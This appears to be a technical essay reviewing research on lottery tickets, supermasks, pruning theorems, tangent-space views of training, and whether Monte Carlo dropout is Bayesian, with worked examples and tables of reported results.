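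In *Find A Winning Sign*, Oh, Baik and Lee (2025) repeatedly trained and pruned a network without ever resetting its weights. They kept only the mask and the sign of each surviving weight, applied these to a new network with randomly drawn weight magnitudes, and trained it. Across several architectures and image datasets, the new network came close to the full network's accuracy.

The new network shared no starting values with the old one, so its success cannot depend on the values first drawn for the old network. The useful information was the mask and the signs, which came from a network that had finished training. An earlier attempt to transfer signs had failed, which Oh and colleagues attribute to batch normalization and similar layers. Their method changes training so that the learned settings of those layers are not needed.

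### Supermasks

If setting weights to zero is a form of training, it might work without any other training. Zhou and colleagues tested this by applying masks to networks with random weights and leaving those weights untrained. An unmasked random network gets about 10% of MNIST digits right, which is chance. With the mask from ordinary magnitude pruning, the same network got nearly 40%. A mask that kept only weights that were large at the end of training and had not changed sign raised accuracy to about 80%. Zhou and colleagues called masks that beat chance in this way supermasks.

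Next they trained the mask itself, giving each weight its own probability of being kept, much as if dropout learned a separate rate for each weight. Gradient descent adjusted these probabilities while the weights stayed frozen. Their best version also rescaled the remaining weights to make up for the removed ones and gave all the weights in a layer the same magnitude. It reached 98.0% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 97.7% for ordinary training of the same network. On CIFAR-10 with Conv-6, it reached 76.5%, compared with 78.3% for ordinary training.

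Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended the method to ImageNet. They gave every frozen weight a score and used only the top-scoring 30% in each layer. Gradient descent raised the scores of weights that would help lower the loss, including weights not in use, so a rejected weight could return. The resulting subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 matches the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34. It keeps 20.6 million of the 69 million weights and classifies 73.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 78.1% for the full Wide ResNet-50 after ordinary training.

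They explain the result with a simple calculation. If a random subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being good enough, the chance that none of S subnetworks is good enough is (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as the network grows. This is an intuition and not a proof, because the formula treats the subnetworks as independent although they share weights. But one of their experiments supports it. With the number of kept weights held fixed, subnetworks chosen from wider networks were more accurate, so having more to choose from helps in itself.

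Newer search methods find much sparser supermasks. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* reports 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a random Wide ResNet-50 with 9.5% of its weights kept, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues' method needed half of them. It also gives the first such results for image-recognition Transformers, including 80% for Swin-T, which reaches 87% with ordinary training.

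Supermasks show that selection alone can produce a capable network. They provide little evidence about whether ordinary training works by selection, because these experiments freeze every weight, leaving selection as the only way to improve the network. Ordinary gradient descent can change every weight, and its changes need not amount to choosing a mask.

### What the theorems prove

Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured that a large enough random network always contains an accurate subnetwork. This is called the strong lottery ticket hypothesis because the subnetwork needs no training. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved a version for networks of rectified units in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). For any target network whose weights are not too large, and any tolerance ε, a random network that is twice as deep and sufficiently wide contains, with high probability, a subnetwork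 whose output is within ε of the target's for every input up to a given size.

The proof approximates the target network one weight at a time. A connection in the target multiplies its input x by some weight w. In the random network, a path through one intermediate unit multiplies x by two random weights. If their product is close to w, the path can stand in for the connection. A rectified unit outputs zero when its input is negative, so each connection needs one path for positive values of x and another for negative ones. With enough random paths, suitable ones almost certainly exist, and the mask removes the rest. Each layer of the target takes up two layers of the random network, so the random network has to be twice as deep.

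If a single random path has to match the target weight, halving the tolerance roughly doubles the number of candidates needed. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, saw that several paths could add up to the target instead. Suppose the target is 0.31 and the available random values are 0.62, −0.45, 0.91, −0.78 and 0.17. The best single value, 0.17, misses by 0.14, but 0.91 − 0.78 + 0.17 = 0.30 misses by only 0.01. Each additional value doubles the number of subsets that can be summed, so halving the tolerance takes only a few more values.

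This greatly reduces the width required. For a target with width d and depth l, Pensia and colleagues calculate that the earlier proof needed a random network wider than the target by a factor that grows like d⁴l², while theirs needs a factor that grows like log(dl). Doubling the target's width multiplies the first factor by 16 and adds only a constant to the second. They also prove that no pruning method can do much better for two-layer networks.

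The logarithm also shows that the solution is stored in the choice of mask, rather than in the random weights it selects from. Specifying one weight to within ε takes about log₂(1/ε) bits, and a mask over that many candidate values contains one bit for each. The mask therefore needs roughly as much information as a list of the target network's weights would.

Pensia and colleagues' theorem also implies that, with high probability, a single random network contains approximations to every target network of the given size. One of its subnetworks classifies digits correctly, another labels every 3 as an 8, and a large enough network would also contain one that behaves deceptively. The presence of a subnetwork at the start therefore cannot explain why training produces that subnetwork's behavior rather than another's.

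Two results from Malach and colleagues limit the theorems further. First, finding the best mask is computationally hard in general, so a practical method may not find a good mask even when one exists. Second, the proofs depend on removing single weights. In networks with one hidden layer, removing whole units is only as powerful as training the last layer and leaving the other weights random, which cannot efficiently approximate even a single rectified unit. Dropout usually removes whole units, so the theorems do not show that its subnetworks include good untrained ones.

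### Many tickets in language models

Frankle and Carbin's experiments used image classifiers that are tiny by current standards. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for tickets in language models during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model already trained on a large body of text attempts problems such as mathematics exercises, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful responses more likely.

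In one experiment, researchers trained only a randomly chosen 1% of the weights in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. Across 20 different random choices, nearly every run matched or beat training all the weights. Any two of these choices have about 1% of their weights in common, as expected by chance. Performance held up reasonably well down to about 0.05% of the weights, then fell sharply at around 0.01%.

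Adewuyi and colleagues conclude that this kind of training has no privileged subnetwork and that almost any sufficiently large random subset of the weights works. They propose that each training step changes the model's behavior only slightly and that only a few directions of change matter, about 44 by their estimate for one task on the smaller model. A random choice of several million weights can then approximate any useful change.

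But their "tickets" are not subnetworks in the sense of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because the mask only determines which weights may change. The other weights keep the values they learned earlier, and the full model produces every answer. A chosen 1% of the weights could not do anything alone. So the experiment does not show that a language model contains many separate competent models. It is evidence against applying the idea of one lucky subnetwork to this stage of training, at least for models of up to 1.5 billion weights. Training with the masks was also less stable and collapsed more often than training all the weights.

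### What a ticket preserves in a toy network

Testing the selection claim requires following candidate parts from the starting weights through the training of the full network, and none of the experiments above does this. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) does, in a setting simple enough to interpret. The networks, most with 16 or 32 hidden units, learn to evaluate a logical formula that is true if all four inputs in at least one of several groups are on. A hidden unit can detect a group by responding positively to all four of its inputs. A unit that counts as evidence against the formula responds positively to one input in a group and negatively to the other three.

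Bebchuk and Shavit could therefore count how many of the four signs were wrong at the start for each pair of a hidden unit and a group. In the full 32-unit network, 59% of the pairs that ended up with a correct pattern had started with at most one wrong sign, compared with 39% of all pairs. Pairs that started out nearly right were thus more likely to end up with a correct pattern. Many of them still did not, especially on units that already had several patterns to carry, and some of the final patterns formed in pairs that had started with two or more wrong signs.

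A further experiment compared masks that kept half of the first layer's weights. A mask derived from the trained network, applied to the original starting weights, led to 76.7% accuracy after retraining, compared with 73.6% for a random mask and 77.1% for the full network. Before retraining, the two masks left about the same overall share of nearly correct places. The first mask's advantage was in the location of those places, since 69% of its eventual patterns began nearly right, compared with 55% for the random mask.

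Even here, the mask creates some of the nearly correct patterns, because removing weights changes what every affected unit responds to. A ticket is therefore not a small finished network already present at the start. In one run, applying the mask to the starting weights brought accuracy to 85.6% before any retraining. Retraining also often rebuilt a pattern on a different hidden unit from the one in the full network.

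This is the most direct support for selection, but it supports selection among many small parts rather than selection of one complete sub-model. Whether a part succeeds depends on what else its units have to do. Bebchuk and Shavit present their work as the study of a model organism and compare it to curing cancer in mice. They leave open whether the same thing happens in larger networks with less tidy tasks.

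## The view that a network is one jointly trained function

On this view, gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to reduce the whole network's error, so how any part changes depends on the rest. Subnetworks are therefore not separate candidates that training could average or choose between. Winning tickets can still exist. Martinelli and colleagues, who make the most detailed case for this view, accept the pruning experiments and dispute only the popular explanation that large networks train well because they contain more tickets.

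### What a lottery would require

For that explanation to work, they argue, subnetworks would need to share three properties with real lottery tickets. The first is sufficiency, meaning that if a network contains a winning subnetwork at the start, the whole network trains successfully. The second is scaling, meaning that the chance of success rises predictably with the number of subnetworks. The third is independence, meaning that the outcome of training a subnetwork does not depend on the weights around it. If subnetworks had all three properties, training one large network would amount to training many small ones in parallel and keeping a successful one.

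To test sufficiency, Martinelli and colleagues used a task where success and failure are easy to tell apart. They trained "student" networks to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", a fixed network with four hidden rectified units. A student with four hidden units can match the teacher exactly, so it either reaches essentially zero error or gets stuck at a higher error. Of 100 such students with random starting weights, 7 succeeded, which makes their starting weights winning tickets.

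They then added one unit with random weights to each winning start, making a five-unit network, and repeated this with 30 random draws. Only about 65% of the runs succeeded, though all of them would have if a winning subnetwork were sufficient. In the rest, adding a single random unit caused failure from a start that works alone.

They also tested tickets from Conv-6, one of Frankle and Carbin's CIFAR-10 networks. They switched half of the removed connections back on. To do as much harm as possible, they searched for values of these regrown weights that would make the ticket's first gradient point away from the one it would have alone. They then trained the enlarged networks normally. These networks ended up less accurate than the tickets at nearly every level of pruning. The exception was the sparsest tickets, where the extra capacity seems to have outweighed the damage.

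Regrown weights with ordinary random values did no harm, and accuracy rose slightly. Martinelli and colleagues correctly reply that one counterexample refutes a general property. But real networks start from random weights, so the CIFAR-10 experiment shows only that the rest of a network can ruin a ticket, and suggests that it usually doesn't. The search also sometimes made the regrown weights larger, which could hurt training by itself. The evidence that random surrounding weights do harm comes from the tiny student networks, where one extra unit is a fifth of the hidden layer.

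### Predicted and measured failure rates

Sufficiency and independence together predict how fast failures should disappear as a network gets wider. If each of N subnetworks fails with probability p, the whole network fails with probability at most p^N, as in Ramanujan and colleagues' calculation for untrained subnetworks. For example, if a four-unit student failed 90% of the time, a network containing N such subnetworks would fail with probability at most 0.9^N.

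| Hidden units | Four-unit subnetworks | Highest predicted failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 5 | 59% |
| 6 | 15 | 21% |
| 7 | 35 | 2.5% |

The table counts subnetworks by their units, but masking individual weights gives far more subnetworks. Each unit in these students has two incoming connections and one outgoing, so a five-unit student has 15 connections and 455 ways to keep 12 of them. With 455 subnetworks, the predicted failure rate would already be below one in 10^20.

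Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,000 students at each width from four to seven units, using a different teacher. Failures became rarer with width, but far more slowly than either count predicts.

Predictions based on fewer tickets came closer to the measured failure rates. If subnetworks count as separate tickets only when they share no units, an eight-unit network holds two tickets instead of 70, and the predicted failure rate falls more slowly than the measured one. If each unit is instead a draw with its own chance of learning one needed feature, the predicted rate falls too fast. Some kind of lottery may therefore still describe these networks, but its tickets would not be the exponentially many subnetworks that made the idea attractive.

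### One error for the whole network

Subnetworks are not independent, most obviously because they share weights. Even without shared weights they would not be independent, because ordinary training computes a single error from the output of the whole network.

Suppose a network's output is the sum of the outputs of two halves that share no weights. The right answer is 1, and the halves output 0.6 and 0.9. If the first half were trained alone, training would raise its output toward 1. But the two outputs add up to 1.5, so training the halves together lowers both. In deeper networks, added units can also change the inputs that other units receive.

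Training on a shared error causes problems even for complete models with their own weights. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) compared training the members of a deep ensemble separately with training them jointly on the loss of their combined prediction. Joint training generally gives worse results, even though the combined prediction is what matters in use. It makes similar members look more diverse than they are, and the ensemble does badly on new data. Dropout boosting, which trains each subnetwork on the ensemble's error instead of its own, also lost dropout's advantage.

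In some settings, though, the parts of a network are nearly independent. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyzes networks that learn addition in which the count starts over after the highest number, as on a clock face. Units learn to represent the numbers as waves, and waves of several frequencies compete within a unit. Each frequency follows its own equations, so it develops without interference from the others. A frequency that starts out strong and well aligned grows faster, and its growth improves its alignment further. The paper proves that the starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

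*It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) describes a similar competition between single units. The first unit to learn a feature wins, its outgoing weights grow, and the loss falls. According to Martinelli and colleagues, the analysis assumes tiny starting weights and periods of training in which each unit responds to a fixed set of examples. They do not rule out lottery properties, but say that nobody has worked out the general conditions for them. In both cases, the competitors are also much smaller than a sub-model that could do the whole task.

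### Escape dimensions

Large networks may train well for some reason other than containing more tickets. Martinelli and colleagues propose that extra width gives gradient descent more ways out of bad minima, which are points where the loss is high but every small change increases it. They call these ways out escape dimensions.

A made-up loss with two adjustable numbers shows the idea:

loss = x² + (1 − y²)²

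If y is fixed at 0, the lowest possible loss is 1, at x = 0. If y can vary, moving it to 1 or −1 lowers the loss to 0. The old minimum is now a saddle, a point where the gradient is still zero but the loss falls in some direction. After a small change to y, gradient descent can lower the loss.

Adding a unit can have the same effect. Copying a hidden unit in a narrow network at a bad minimum, and dividing its outgoing weight between the two copies, gives a wider network that computes the same function and still has zero gradient. But the two copies can now change independently. Theorems going back to 2000, first for one hidden layer and later for deeper networks, show that this generally turns the minimum into a set of saddles. Each further unit can add more directions that lower the loss.

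Martinelli and colleagues show this happening in a three-unit student that got stuck at an error of about 10⁻⁴ while learning from a four-unit teacher. When they started again from the same weights but with one unit split in two, the wider student followed almost the same path and slowed down near the old minimum. Then the two copies separated, and the student went on to match the teacher. In another example, a student that grew from four units to five escaped one bad minimum but ended in another, at a lower loss.

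A larger experiment used a teacher with 30 hidden units, trained on MNIST, and 50 students at each of several widths. With little extra width, most students ended at a high loss and a few at a low one. As the width grew, more students reached a low loss, and the loss of the unsuccessful ones gradually fell. Having more winning tickets would explain why more students succeeded but not why the loss of the others fell, while escape dimensions would explain both.

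The theory does not yet predict how often training succeeds. For student networks more than about 1.5 times as wide as necessary, the sets of perfect solutions outnumber the saddles inherited from narrower networks. But these counts do not give the chance of reaching either kind of point, and flat regions near saddles can slow or trap training. The theory also covers only whether training reaches a low loss, not how well the network handles new data. The theory and the selection claim are competing explanations of why width helps. The theory does not bear on the averaging claim, because a jointly trained network could still output something close to the mean of its subnetworks.

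### Masking as a form of training

Supermasks, masks that make an untrained network perform well, seem to be the best evidence that useful subnetworks exist from the start, but John Wentworth disputed this in the discussion of the 2021 post *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. The post responds to a summary by Daniel Kokotajlo that amounts to the selection claim, in which a subnetwork is already decent at the task before training.

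Wentworth finds it implausible that a random network contains a unit that reliably responds to dogs. A supermask can uncover a subnetwork that recognizes dogs, but only by disconnecting it from the rest of the network. In the intact network, the same units receive other inputs and compute something different, so finding the mask is itself a form of training. If their activity in the intact network has no significant correlation with dogs, nothing would lead gradient descent to strengthen them for recognizing dogs.

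He illustrates the point with an imaginary network in which many connections join every pair of units, with weights that are powers of two, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. To get a total weight of 0.625 between two units, a mask keeps the connections of 1/2 and 1/8 and removes the others. Choosing the right connections between every pair can produce any circuit with that number of units. The network is the same whatever the task, so anything specific to dogs, digits or another subject comes from the mask.

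One commenter replied that real networks differ from this example because their starting weights are random. Each connection belongs to many subcircuits, some useful and some harmful, and its gradient reflects how much it contributes to the good ones relative to the bad ones. Gradient descent could then favor good subcircuits even if no single unit yet carries their output. The commenter thought that Wentworth was overstating how wrong the simple picture is, and Wentworth called that plausible. Another commenter asked why a single unit should have to detect dogs, since gradient descent could easily find a weighted combination of units that does.

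The reply about gradients describes dropout well, because each dropout update combines the gradients of subnetworks that each have their own loss. Ordinary training computes only the full network's loss, and in the example of the two halves this pushed a part away from what it would have learned alone. A weight's gradient still shows whether changing the weight would help with the rest of the network as it is, but it doesn't measure how well the subnetworks containing that weight would perform alone.

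Flint runs into the same difficulty in *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021), which describes the hypothesis as the view that a network is "an ensemble of a huge number of sparse subnetworks". Flint points out that even if one subnetwork would do well alone, the network may have no unit that expresses that subnetwork's output, because each unit's output generally combines exponentially many subnetworks.

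### Tickets in the tangent space

Wentworth's post proposes replacing subnetworks with a different kind of ticket. Write f(x, θ) for the output of a network with input x and weights θ, and θ₀ for the starting weights. If training changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, the new output is approximately

F(x) = f(x, θ₀) + Δθ · df/dθ(x, θ₀)

The derivative df/dθ has one number per weight, measuring how strongly the output for x responds to a small change in that weight. The dot means multiplying each weight's change by that weight's number and adding up the results. Every choice of Δθ gives a different function F. These functions are Wentworth's tickets, and together they make up the tangent space of the network at its starting weights.

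For example, suppose a network with two weights outputs a·b·x, starting from a = 1 and b = 2. If both weights rise by 0.1, the exact output is 2.31x and the linear approximation gives 2.3x. If both rise by 1, the exact output is 6x, but the approximation gives 5x. The approximation is accurate only while the weights stay close to their starting values.

When the linear approximation works, training reduces to solving linear equations, with one equation per training example and one unknown per weight. Large networks often have more weights than examples, so there are many solutions. In Wentworth's picture, training discards every ticket that doesn't fit the data and in effect picks one of the rest at random.

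This version avoids the objection about masks because each ticket is a function of the whole network, but it makes the selection claim much weaker. Fitting a straight line to points "selects" one line from all possible lines in the same sense, and nobody would call those lines competing sub-models.

How much of real training the formula describes depends on how far the network moves from its starting point. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that the weights barely move if the hidden layers become infinitely wide under the standard scaling, which is called the lazy regime. In the rich regime, the network's internal representations adapt to the task. For very wide networks, the width, the learning rate and the size of the starting weights together determine which regime applies.

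In the lazy regime, the output can change even though the hidden units barely do. If 10,000 units each shift their contribution by 0.0001 in the same direction, the output moves by 1. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a 2021 reply to work of the kind Wentworth relied on, argues that such a network cannot develop useful internal features. Any unit that detects cars would have to do so from the start, which Wentworth finds implausible for units that detect dogs. The linear picture would also allow little transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task learns a related one from few examples.

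In the discussion of that post, Wentworth objected that features might be combinations of units instead of single units, and that the linear model's good performance suggested it captured what matters. The post's author replied by citing a comparison between ordinary training and solving the linear equations for the same networks. The linear solution lost about 0.5% accuracy on MNIST, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on a subset of ImageNet. Making the networks much wider narrowed the gap but did not close it. Wentworth said the result moved him moderately toward the view that linear models do not learn features.

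Later work mostly agrees. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) states that linearized networks miss the strong feature learning of ordinary ones and often lead theorists to overestimate how much data training needs. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) examined a simplified version of attention, the operation Transformers use to combine information from different parts of a text, and found that widening the network moved it further from the lazy regime. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disagrees, defining features so that they can evolve even in the lazy regime. But it agrees that in a network with one hidden layer, the outputs of that layer stay random and fixed, so the disagreement is partly about what to call a feature.

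Feature learning undermines the idea that training chooses from a fixed set of tickets. As the hidden units change, the derivatives in the formula change too, so training can reach functions that were not in the tangent space at the start.

The linear picture may suit the fine-tuning of language models better. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites recent evidence that fine-tuning is close to linear. That would fit Adewuyi and colleagues' finding that training almost any random 1% of a language model's weights works about as well as training them all. But θ₀ would then be the weights of an already trained model, and the tickets would be small adjustments to those weights.

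### Tickets relearn an earlier solution

If subnetworks are not independent candidates, the success of winning tickets still needs an explanation. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) found that a ticket returns to the solution that produced its mask. They compared three sparse networks with the same mask: the pruned network with its trained weights, the ticket, and a network with new random starting weights. They tested LeNet5 on MNIST with 95% of the weights removed, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 80% removed. For ResNet-50, they took the ticket's starting weights from step 2,000 of training because the original ones did not work.

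The tickets started closer to the pruned solution than the random networks did, and training increased the contrast. For ResNet-50, the trained ticket was at a distance of 39 from the pruned solution, compared with 216 for a network trained from random weights. There was no loss barrier when the weights of the trained ticket and the pruned solution were mixed, so by the usual test they share a basin. The networks trained from random weights appeared to lie in a different basin.

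Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, support this, though in their experiments retrained tickets reached the same region as before, but not necessarily the same basin. Using a more stable training method, the researchers could also reset large networks all the way to their original starting weights. They conclude that iterative magnitude pruning could not have found these tickets without first training the full network.

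Returning to the same solution does not rule out selection, because if the starting weights had already singled out a subnetwork, its ticket would also be expected to end up there. The LeNet5 result therefore fits both accounts. The ResNet-50 result is harder to reconcile with selection from the start, because that ticket needed rewinding.

Evci and colleagues also measured how differently the networks behave. They trained the ResNet-50 ticket five times with different random seeds and averaged the predictions, then did the same for the two comparison groups in the table.

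| Five ResNet-50 networks | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the ensemble | Images on which two members disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained from the ticket | 75.7% | 76.3% | 8.9% |
| Same mask, random starting weights | 71.2% | 74.1% | 20.4% |
| Pruned from separately trained networks | 75.7% | 77.8% | 16.2% |

The retrained tickets are as accurate as the separately trained networks, but averaging them improves accuracy by only about half a percentage point, compared with more than two for the separately trained networks. On MNIST, Evci and colleagues tested whether a shared start alone could explain why the tickets are so similar, and found that networks trained repeatedly from one set of random weights disagreed about seven times as often as the tickets did. Retraining a ticket therefore mostly produces near-copies of one solution, so tickets are a poor source of the varied models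 an ensemble needs.

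## Whether dropout's average is a Bayesian one

A network trained with dropout comes close to the average of its subnetworks, at least on data like its training data. A Bayesian average would weight each subnetwork by its posterior probability. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) argued that training with dropout is approximate Bayesian inference, and that the spread of the subnetworks' answers therefore measures the network's uncertainty.

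### Variational inference with random masks

The posterior over all of a network's weight settings is too complicated to compute. Variational inference replaces it with the closest member, q, of some simpler family of distributions. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Nobody can compute the divergence from an unknown posterior directly, but it splits into three parts:

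KL(q, posterior) = (average over q of −log P(data | weights)) + KL(q, prior) + log P(data)

The last part does not depend on q, so minimizing the other two is enough. The first is the training loss, averaged over networks drawn from q. The second grows as q moves away from the prior, which makes q less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

Gal and Ghahramani build their family from random masks. Each layer has a table of numbers, M. For each unit, a draw from q either sets all the outgoing weights to their values in M, with probability p, or sets them all to zero. Training adjusts M but not p.

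To estimate the first part of the objective, they make one draw from q for each training example. Each draw amounts to choosing a random mask, so the estimate is the loss of a random subnetwork, exactly as in dropout. For the second part they use a bell-shaped prior centered on zero, and approximate the divergence by a constant plus a multiple of the squared numbers in M. That is weight decay. After rescaling, the objective is

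average dropout loss + p·l²/(2τN) × (sum of the squared weights)

Here N is the number of examples, l measures how strongly the prior favors small weights, and τ is one divided by the variance of the noise in the data.

This is the usual objective for dropout with weight decay. The argument covers networks of any depth with dropout before every layer of weights, so an engineer who trained such a network purely for accuracy would also find an approximate posterior. The original derivation uses deep Gaussian processes, Bayesian models that assign probabilities directly to functions. *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015), by the same two researchers, derives the objective for a neural network's weights without using them.

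### An infinite divergence

The approximation of the second part hides the fact that the KL divergence between q and a bell-shaped prior is infinite whatever M is. Such a prior gives a weight no chance of being exactly zero, or any other exact value, while q makes it exactly zero with probability 1 − p. Strictly speaking, the family therefore has no closest member.

Gal and Ghahramani get around this by spreading each exact value into a very narrow bell curve. The divergence grows without limit as the curve narrows, so they stop at a width of about 10⁻³³, which a computer in effect treats as a point. The resulting large term is constant, so it does not affect which M is best. The approximation also assumes many hidden units.

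*Variational Bayesian Dropout Pitfalls and Fixes* argues that the mismatch leaves the variational objective ill-defined. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) still use the Bayesian reading in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, extending it to a training method that randomly skips whole blocks of layers. They concede that the divergence is ill-posed, replace it with weight decay, and describe ordinary training as a practical surrogate for the Bayesian objective.

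The workaround does not harm training, because a constant leaves the gradients unchanged. But it means that minimizing the objective does not guarantee that q resembles the posterior, and only a direct comparison can show whether it does.

### Monte Carlo dropout

If q is a good approximation, it is easy to get uncertainty estimates from it. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training and runs the same input through the network many times, with a new random mask each time. The mean of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread is a measure of uncertainty. For numerical predictions, Gal and Ghahramani add 1/τ to the variance of the outputs to allow for noise in the data. They used 1,000 passes to draw smooth graphs but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate of the mean. For classification, the method takes an arithmetic mean of the probabilities, as Bayesian model averaging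 does, whereas weight scaling approximates a geometric mean.

Gal and Ghahramani trained a convolutional network on MNIST and gave it twelve images of a 1, each rotated further than the last. The network classified the first five as a 1, the next two as a 5 and the rest as a 7. On the middle images, the probability of the winning digit could vary from nearly 0 to nearly 1 depending on the dropout mask. This spread was a useful sign that the network's classifications of those images were unreliable.

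They also compared Monte Carlo dropout with two specialized Bayesian methods on ten regression datasets, and dropout gave the true test values a higher average log-probability on all ten. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose τ by its performance on held-out data, and 1/τ adds the same variance to every prediction. On the Boston housing data, dropout scored −2.46 and the better of the specialized methods −2.57. The same network with a dropout rate of zero scored −2.59, almost matching that method, even though its predictions did not vary between masks and their only variance was 1/τ.

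### Weights that the evidence never moves

With n units, the chance of drawing a particular mask that keeps k of them is p^k·(1 − p)^(n−k). The designer chooses p and the training data don't change it, whereas posterior weights change with the evidence, as in the coin example.

The earlier two-unit network, whose units add 2 and −1 to the logit, shows how much the two kinds of weight can differ. Suppose its connection weights stay fixed, and ten examples with the same input all belong to the first class.

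| Units kept | Probability of the first class | Weight under dropout | Posterior weight after ten examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.003 |
| First only | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.863 |
| Second only | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.000006 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.134 |

The arithmetic mean under dropout's weights stays at 0.60, while the posterior average rises to 0.86.

In real training, the ten examples would change the connection weights and therefore the subnetworks' predictions. Evidence affects a dropout ensemble only in this way, so it can improve a bad subnetwork but can't reduce its share of the average.

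A defender of the Bayesian reading can accept all this. Variational inference requires only that q as a whole be close to the posterior, not that every component have the right weight. Adjusting M moves the components, which might make up for their fixed weights. If so, q should narrow as data accumulate, as a posterior normally does.

### More data, same spread

A simple case shows that dropout's average need not be Bayesian. Suppose a network has 100 identical hidden units that each add the same amount, m, to the output, and dropout keeps each unit with probability 0.5. The training data are noisy measurements of a quantity whose true value is 1. With squared error and no weight decay, dropout's loss is lowest when m is about 0.0198. The subnetworks' outputs then have a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.099.

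These figures are the same for any amount of data, apart from chance variation in the measurements. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the prior is nearly flat, the posterior's standard deviation after N measurements is 1/√N, which is 0.5 for 4 measurements, 0.1 for 100 and 0.001 for a million. Dropout's spread is therefore about right for 100 measurements, but five times too small for 4 and about a hundred times too large for a million.

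Osband raised this objection in a 2016 note. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state it as a lemma that duplicating the whole dataset any number of times leaves dropout's distribution unchanged. They admit that the lemma is somewhat contrived. It also assumes that weight decay does not depend on the number of examples, N, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's formula divides it by N. Under that formula, duplicating the data weakens the weight decay and can shift the weights a little. The objection still holds, because the weight decay shrinks as N grows but the randomness of the masks does not.

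The failure matters most for systems that learn by trial and error, which should explore while they know little and stop once they know enough. Gal and Ghahramani had reported that dropout worked well for exploration in a small simulated world. An agent that used a fresh random mask for each decision reached a good level of reward after 25 batches of training, while one that explored by making occasional random moves needed 175. Osband and colleagues found that dropout performed poorly on harder tasks, in which the only reward comes at the end of a long series of moves that each carry a small penalty.

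One of Gal and Ghahramani's results seems to contradict this. On about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 started training with different spreads and finished with almost the same one. They suggest that both networks had converged on the uncertainty of the underlying Gaussian process. But the comparison varied the dropout rate, not the amount of data, so it does not show that more data would narrow the spread. The two rates also do not give similar spreads in every network. In the network with 100 identical units, they would give spreads of 0.033 and 0.050.

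In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept that the dropout rate must fall toward zero as data accumulate, and they call the effect of a fixed rate a "degeneracy". They learn the rate instead. The variational objective contains a term that depends only on the rate, which can be ignored when the rate is fixed. This term pulls the rate toward 0.5, more strongly in wide layers, and its influence shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of data points. Gradient descent cannot easily adjust the probability of an all-or-nothing event, so they replace each zero or one in the mask with a number in between, usually close to zero or one, that changes smoothly with the rate.

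They tested the method on noisy points from a straight line. With 10 points, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer except the input layer. With 10,000 points, those rates fell to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the spread of the predictions narrowed. The input layer's rate stayed close to zero however many points there were.

This answers part of the objection. Osband and colleagues reply that the method does not guarantee how quickly the approximation improves or how far it is from exact inference. The method also learns only one dropout rate per layer, so the data can reduce the weight of every mask that drops many units but cannot favor one unit over another in the same layer. In the two-unit network, the subnetwork with only the first unit would still have the same weight as the one with only the second, although the evidence favors the first by more than 100,000 to one.

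### Prior weights and artificial peaks

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that Monte Carlo dropout changes the Bayesian model by attaching an on-off switch to every weight, with a prior probability p of being on. Full Bayesian inference would use the data to update both the weights and the switches. Dropout instead finds a single best value for each weight and draws the switches from their prior. The average therefore weights each subnetwork by its prior probability, which training never updates.

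Le Folgoc and colleagues then examined a regression problem with a known exact posterior. The model adds up ten fixed bump-shaped functions, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient. Monte Carlo dropout keeps or drops each coefficient, so all its probability is divided among 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. None of these was the true set of coefficients, so the true model had zero probability under dropout. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to dropout's distribution was infinite, compared with 3.2 for a standard approximation with a separate bell curve for each coefficient and 0.8 for one that also allowed correlations between coefficients.

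Taken alone, this test is harsh. A single trained network also fails it, and so would any finite ensemble, because a finite set of guesses will almost never include the exact value of a continuous quantity. An ensemble could still predict well if its guesses were close to that value.

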